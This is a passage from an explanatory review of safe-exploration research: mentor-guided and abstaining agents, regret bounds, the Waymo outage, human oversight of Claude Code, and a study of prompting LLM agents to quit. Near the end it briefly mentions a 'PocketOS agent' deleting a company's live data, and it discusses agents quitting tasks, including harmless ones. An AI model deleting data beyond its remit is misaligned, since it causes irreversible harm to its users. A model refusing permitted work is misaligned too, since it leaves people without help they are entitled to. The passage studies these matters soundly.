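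Pareto optimality, the standard that Riou and colleagues used for bandits that can go broke, can't distinguish between policies when all computable environments count. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy then meets the standard, because some environment always rewards that policy and punishes its rivals. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

A designer also has to decide what a universal prior implies about death. Some of its hypotheses predict the agent's observations only up to a certain point. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, note that the missing probability can be read as the chance that the agent dies, but argue that reading it as total ignorance about what comes next is just as natural. The same plan can have different values under the two readings.

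Infra-Bayesianism avoids some of these choices by leaving certain probabilities unspecified and planning for the worst case among them. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a simple agent of this kind in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. The agent chose between two arms, one giving a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In risky worlds, but not in safe ones, the better arm also had a small chance of losing 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent had no prior about which kind of world it was in. The table compares it with Bayesian agents that always chose the arm with the higher expected reward.

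| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

In dangerous worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian agent with the right prior. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret equaled the loss from choosing the worse arm 99 times, so it hardly ever chose the better one.

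A less extreme prior would have given much the same protection. The regret figures imply that each pull of the better arm in a risky world had a 1% chance of a catastrophe, which made the average loss 10 points. A Bayesian agent that knew which arm was better would avoid it once it put the chance of a risky world above about 4%. The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't need a probability for risky worlds, but somebody still had to tell it that they were possible and what they were like.

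## Asking for help or declining to act

Mentee and the pessimistic agent need their mentors less over time, but their guarantees do not cover how quickly this happens. For simpler environments, researchers have worked out how many questions an agent has to ask and how much reward it loses. They have also studied an agent that can decline to act but has nobody to ask.

### A mentor who never enters traps

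Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, starts from a version of the Heaven-or-Hell problem, where one of two untried actions leads to a trap. On each step, the agent can act for itself or delegate to a mentor, who chooses the action while the agent watches. If the mentor never enters traps, the agent needs to delegate only once, because it can infer that the action the mentor takes is safe.

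In every state, Kosoy's mentor must never take an action that destroys long-run value, and must take the best long-run action with a probability above some small ε. Meeting these conditions requires very little skill. In a bandit problem with ten harmless arms, someone who pulls arms uniformly at random meets them for any ε below 0.1. If one arm gives a reward of 1 and the others give nothing, this mentor averages 0.1 per step, and so does an agent that always delegates. An agent that relies on the mentor only to learn what is safe can outperform it by finding the rewarding arm and averaging nearly 1 per step.

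The agent starts with a finite list of N hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the mentor's behaviour in it. It chooses actions by a form of Thompson sampling, but before taking an action it checks whether the mentor might take the same one under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, the action is safe whichever hypothesis is true; otherwise the agent delegates to the mentor. The agent also drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold η, so that it doesn't keep delegating forever because of a very unlikely danger.

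The agent can't delegate endlessly. It delegates only when its hypotheses differ on what the mentor might do, so watching the mentor helps to tell them apart. Kosoy proves that each delegation gives the agent, on average, information of at least order ηε, and the agent has only ln N to learn in total. For an agent with an effective horizon of H = 1/(1 − γ) steps, the number of delegations grows like H^(1/4) and regret against the best possible policy grows like H^(3/4). Ignoring constants, a horizon of 100 million steps would mean 100 delegations and an average regret of 0.01 per step.

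However, the regret bound is uninformative until H exceeds roughly N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + the number of actions). With two actions and ε = 0.1, that is about 28 million steps for ten hypotheses and about 55 trillion for 100. The agent also treats anything the mentor might do as safe. If the mentor takes a dangerous action and no harm follows, the agent learns that the action is harmless.

### Why a falling average risk is not enough

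An agent in the real world rarely sees exactly the same situation twice, so it can't learn what is safe one state at a time. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) allows an unlimited number of situations and lets the agent ask a mentor for help. The payoff on each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe on that step, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of surviving the whole run. Regret is the mentor's chance of surviving the run minus the agent's. The agent never observes the payoffs, because people normally see only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. It learns only from what the mentor does.

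The usual goal of making the average loss per step vanish is too weak here. Suppose an agent runs for T steps and has a 1/√T risk of a fatal error on each. The risk per step vanishes as T grows, but at T = 10,000 it is still 1%, and the agent has practically no chance of surviving all 10,000 steps. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total regret to approach zero as T grows, while the number of questions the agent asks grows more slowly than T.

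They assume that knowledge transfers between similar situations, which they call local generalisation. If m(s) is the mentor's action in situation s and μ(s, a) is the payoff of action a there, then for any other situation s′

|μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′))| ≤ L · (distance between s and s′)

If L is 0.1 and the situations are 0.2 apart, copying what the mentor did in the other situation adds at most 2 percentage points to the risk. The distance has to reflect what matters for choosing an action. In an example from Plaut and colleagues, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray normally call for similar treatment, but if the risk of cancer jumped at 3 mm, a good distance measure would have to place them far apart.

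This assumption alone does not make the problem solvable. Suppose each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and that range is divided into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly risky, and knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help the agent predict it in another. With L = 1, local generalisation keeps the average risk of the wrong action down to 1 in 40,000. An agent that takes a million steps and asks 1,000 questions has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, so it takes the wrong action about 450,000 times. Its chance of survival is about 1 in 77,000, although the mentor would certainly survive. Plaut and colleagues prove that the worst-case regret of any agent approaches 1, the maximum, if the number of questions it asks grows more slowly than the number of steps it takes.

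The agent fails because the mentor's behaviour follows no pattern. The positive results assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of limited complexity, such as rules of the form "brake if the obstacle is closer than x metres". The usual measure of complexity is the VC dimension d, the largest number of situations for which the class contains every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. For the braking rules, d is 1. The results also require either some randomness in the situations or a stricter limit on the class.

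### When the agent asks

On each step, the agent does the following:

1. It predicts what the mentor would do, using a weighted set of candidate policies.
2. Among the unfamiliar situations it has asked about before, it finds the nearest one in which the mentor took the predicted action.
3. If that situation is further away than a threshold ε, the agent asks, copies the mentor and records the answer.
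4. Otherwise it takes the predicted action. Every so often, at random, it also asks in familiar situations and reduces the weights of policies that predicted wrongly.

The random questions limit how often the agent makes mistakes, and the distance rule limits how bad each mistake can be. Plaut and colleagues prove this in three steps, each turning a solution to an easier problem into a solution to a harder one.

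The analysis starts with a standard learner that sees the mentor's answer on every step and makes about d · ln T mistakes over T steps. If the learner sees the answer on only k random steps on average, the bound on its mistakes grows by a factor of at most T/k. The rule about distance limits the risk added by each mistake to L · ε. If n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation, the analysis sets k to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) and ε to T^(−1/(n+1)). For n = 1, L = 1 and a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, this gives about 32,000 random questions, 32 mistakes and a distance threshold of 0.001, so the total added risk is about 3%.

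The last step extends the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward in an MDP with traps. The agent can earn less reward than the mentor by choosing worse actions or ending up in worse states. Because the agent never sees the payoffs, its guarantee holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalisation, including ones in which "catastrophe" means entering states the mentor would probably have avoided. If the total chance of this is at most R, the agent loses at most about R · T in reward, which is 3% of the maximum in the example. Since R approaches zero as T grows, regret grows more slowly than T, even if the environment has traps and the agent is never reset.

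Unlike Kosoy's agent, this one does not use rewards and only tries to match the mentor, so the guarantee is only as good as the mentor. If a mentor has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe over the run, an agent with almost no regret may have nearly the same chance. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if nobody can provide a mentor who is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid the application.

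### The price of many dimensions

Regret and the number of questions both have bounds of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), ignoring constants and logarithms. The share of steps on which the agent asks a question therefore shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+2)). The table shows how many steps it takes for this expression to fall to one in ten.

| Dimensions | Steps needed | Time at one step per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 3 hours |
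| 2 | 1 million | 12 days |
| 5 | 1 trillion | 32,000 years |
| 10 | 10^22 | 23,000 times the age of the universe |

Each extra dimension makes the wait 100 times longer. The agent has to ask about enough situations to have a relevant one close to any it may face. Placing points 0.1 apart takes about 10 points on a unit line, 100 on a unit square and 10 billion in a ten-dimensional unit cube.

These are worst-case bounds, and an agent whose situations cluster together could need far fewer questions. Plaut and colleagues also expect that an initial set of recorded demonstrations would help considerably. Still, a camera image consists of thousands of numbers, so for a robot that navigates by sight the theorem shows that safe learning is possible in principle and says almost nothing about how long it would take. (The pessimistic agent of Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer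 AI agents*, yields to mentors less and less often and has regret of roughly T^(2/3) against the best of them, whatever the dimension, but no computer could run it exactly.)

### Committing or abstaining without a mentor

In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) study an agent that cannot ask for help. On each step it observes a situation and either commits, by following a policy it already has, or abstains. Abstaining always gives a reward of 0 and reveals nothing about what committing would have given. Committing gives at most 1 but can lose any amount. The policy is known to work in one familiar situation, and its reward changes by at most L per unit of distance between situations, so committing could turn out worse the further the agent is from the familiar situation.

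An agent that commits even once without considering how familiar the situation is can have infinite expected regret. Suppose half of all situations lie at distance 2 from the familiar one, a quarter at distance 4, an eighth at distance 8 and so on. The average distance is 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite. If committing at distance x gives a reward of 1 − Lx, an agent that always commits on its first step has an expected regret of at least L times the average distance, minus 1, which is also infinite. Later steps can't reduce it, because regret on a step is never negative. The same proof works for agents that commit with some fixed probability, or that wait a fixed number of steps before committing. Standard bandit algorithms also have infinite expected regret here, because they start by trying every option.

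Caution does not help if every situation is unfamiliar. Suppose all situations in a run of T steps lie at distance T. In a good world committing always gives 1, and in a bad world it gives 1 − LT. The agent receives only zeros until it commits, so its chance of ever committing is the same in both worlds. It loses at least LT − 1 if it commits in the bad world and T if it never commits in the good one. With L = 1 and 1,000 steps, these losses are 999 and 1,000. If the two worlds are equally likely, any agent's expected regret is therefore at least about 500, and it grows in proportion to T.

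Between these extremes, an agent can learn safely by exploring only where it can recover from the worst result. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm abstains in every situation farther than about ln T from the familiar one. It divides the trusted region within that distance into small cells and tracks the average reward from committing in each. It keeps committing in a cell until the average is negative even after adding margins for noise and for differences within the cell, and then abstains there permanently. With L = 1 and a million steps, a commitment inside the region can lose at most about 14 points, which the agent can recover.

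The expected regret has a bound of order

(L + σ²) · T^((n+1)/(n+2)) · (ln T)^(n+1) + T · P(distance ≥ ln T)

where σ measures the noise in the rewards. The first term covers learning inside the trusted region, and the second covers the reward the agent misses by abstaining outside it. Both grow more slowly than T if the situations come independently from one fixed distribution. Dimension is again a problem. For a run of 500,000 steps, the trusted region contains about 2,100 cells in one dimension, 380,000 in two and 25 million in three, which is fifty cells for every step.

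Liaw and Plaut simulated runs of up to 500,000 steps in one dimension, comparing their algorithm with always committing, always abstaining and a standard upper-confidence-bound algorithm. When committing always gave a reward of 1, caution had no benefit, but their algorithm still did well. When committing in situation x gave a reward of 1 − |x|, the result depended on how often extreme situations occurred. They were rare under a normal distribution, and the standard algorithm also succeeded. Under a Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values much more often, the standard algorithm did terribly, while theirs learned where to commit.

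This happens because the extremes are so large. Under the Cauchy distribution, the best possible policy earns about 140,000 points in 500,000 steps. The most extreme situation in such a run typically lies hundreds of thousands of units away, so one commitment there would lose more than the policy earns in the whole run. The cautious algorithm abstains in about 5% of situations because they fall outside its trusted region. It gives up that 5% of the reward even when committing would have been safe everywhere.

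The trusted region of Liaw and Plaut's agent depends only on the length of the run, whereas ActSafe expands its set of permitted policies as it gathers evidence. Liaw and Plaut suggest a similar extension. Their agent also has to know L and the level of noise in advance. A more basic limitation is that no single loss in their model is permanent. Losing a million points ruins a run of a million steps but not a run of a billion, so the model doesn't capture harms such as a patient's death, which no later gain can make up for.

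### When help is slow and waiting does harm

These models assume that a mentor answers at once or that abstaining is harmless, but neither was true for Waymo's robotaxis during a power outage in San Francisco in December 2025. The cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes ask a person to confirm. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions on the Saturday of the outage, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and the delays added to congestion. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage also disrupted mobile networks, and warned that hundreds of stalled robotaxis could block roads in an earthquake, flood or fire.

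A low average rate of questions would not have prevented this, because the same event made the streets unfamiliar to every car at once. Suppose each of 1,000 cars asks one question every 100 minutes and each answer takes an operator one minute. Twelve operators can keep up. If a blackout makes each car ask every five minutes, 200 questions arrive every minute and the backlog grows by 188 a minute. The cars would then need a safe way to act on their own, such as pulling out of traffic, which designers have to provide in advance.

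Mentors also make mistakes. If a mentor has a 0.1% chance of entering a trap each time it takes over, the chance of entering one over 100 requests for help is nearly 10%. People may also watch complex work less closely. According to Anthropic figures reported by The Decoder, some form of human oversight covers 87% of the actions its models take through tools on simple tasks, but 67% on complex ones. Experienced users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, tend to let it run and step in when something goes wrong. Stepping in afterward works for a bad edit but is too late for a deleted database. The agent's own questions may therefore matter more, and on complex tasks Claude Code pauses to ask more often than people interrupt it.

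### Recognising an unfamiliar situation

Plaut and colleagues' agent has to measure distances between situations perfectly. They compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which is a major open problem. Measuring these distances is especially hard for a language model, because a command that deletes a test volume and one that deletes a company's live data may differ by a few characters in an identifier. By any measure based on wording, the PocketOS agent was in a familiar situation and had no reason to ask for help. A useful measure would have to reflect what the command would do, which the agent didn't know.

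*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) uses disagreement between policies, rather than distance, to decide when a learner should stop. The learner has an expert's recorded actions from one environment, but only the situations the expert passed through in a new one. It follows one policy that fits the recorded actions and stops as soon as any of a small set of other policies that fit equally well would act differently. The method limits both how often the learner stops in the original environment and how much worse than the expert it does in the new one before stopping.

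The amount of data required depends on the logarithm of the number of candidate policies, not on the dimension of the situations. With a million candidates, about 2 million recorded runs in each environment are enough to guarantee, with 95% confidence, a stopping rate of at most 10% and a loss of at most 10% of the maximum. A trillion candidates require only twice as many runs. However, an expert must already have been through the new environment, and the guarantee doesn't cover what happens after the learner stops.

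A simpler method is to let a language model judge whether to act. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 144 tasks with simulated tools such as bank accounts and smart locks. The instructions were harmless but left out something important. In one example, a user asks the agent to give Alice Smith access for a delivery, but it is unclear which person the user means. The strictest prompt told the model to quit if it lacked information or could not rule out negative consequences. Another model scored safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. The table compares this prompt with one that did not mention quitting.

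| Model | Safety: normal prompt | Safety: told when to quit | Helpfulness: normal prompt | Helpfulness: told when to quit | Tasks quit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 | 2.22 | 1.05 | 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 1.87 | 1.16 | 0.85 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 | 2.11 | 1.96 | 1.91 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0% |

Across all 12 models, safety rose by 0.40 on average and helpfulness fell by only 0.03. Merely mentioning that the model could quit raised safety by 0.17. Bonagiri and colleagues conclude that models have a "compulsion to act" that only explicit instructions overcome. Some weaker models hardly responded even to these instructions.

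The small loss of helpfulness probably understates how much quitting would reduce helpfulness in ordinary use. Every task contained a hidden danger, and the simulator was set up to bring it out, so when an agent quit, it often gave up work it would have done badly. Bonagiri and colleagues did not test how often the models would quit clear and harmless tasks. The prompt, read literally, would apply to many of those too, since an agent can rarely rule out every negative consequence.

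GPT-5's safety score was nearly as high as Claude 4 Sonnet's, though GPT-5 quit only a sixth as often and was almost twice as helpful. GPT-5 was already the safest model under the normal prompt. A more capable agent may therefore need to stop less often, provided it can tell which of the remaining tasks are dangerous.
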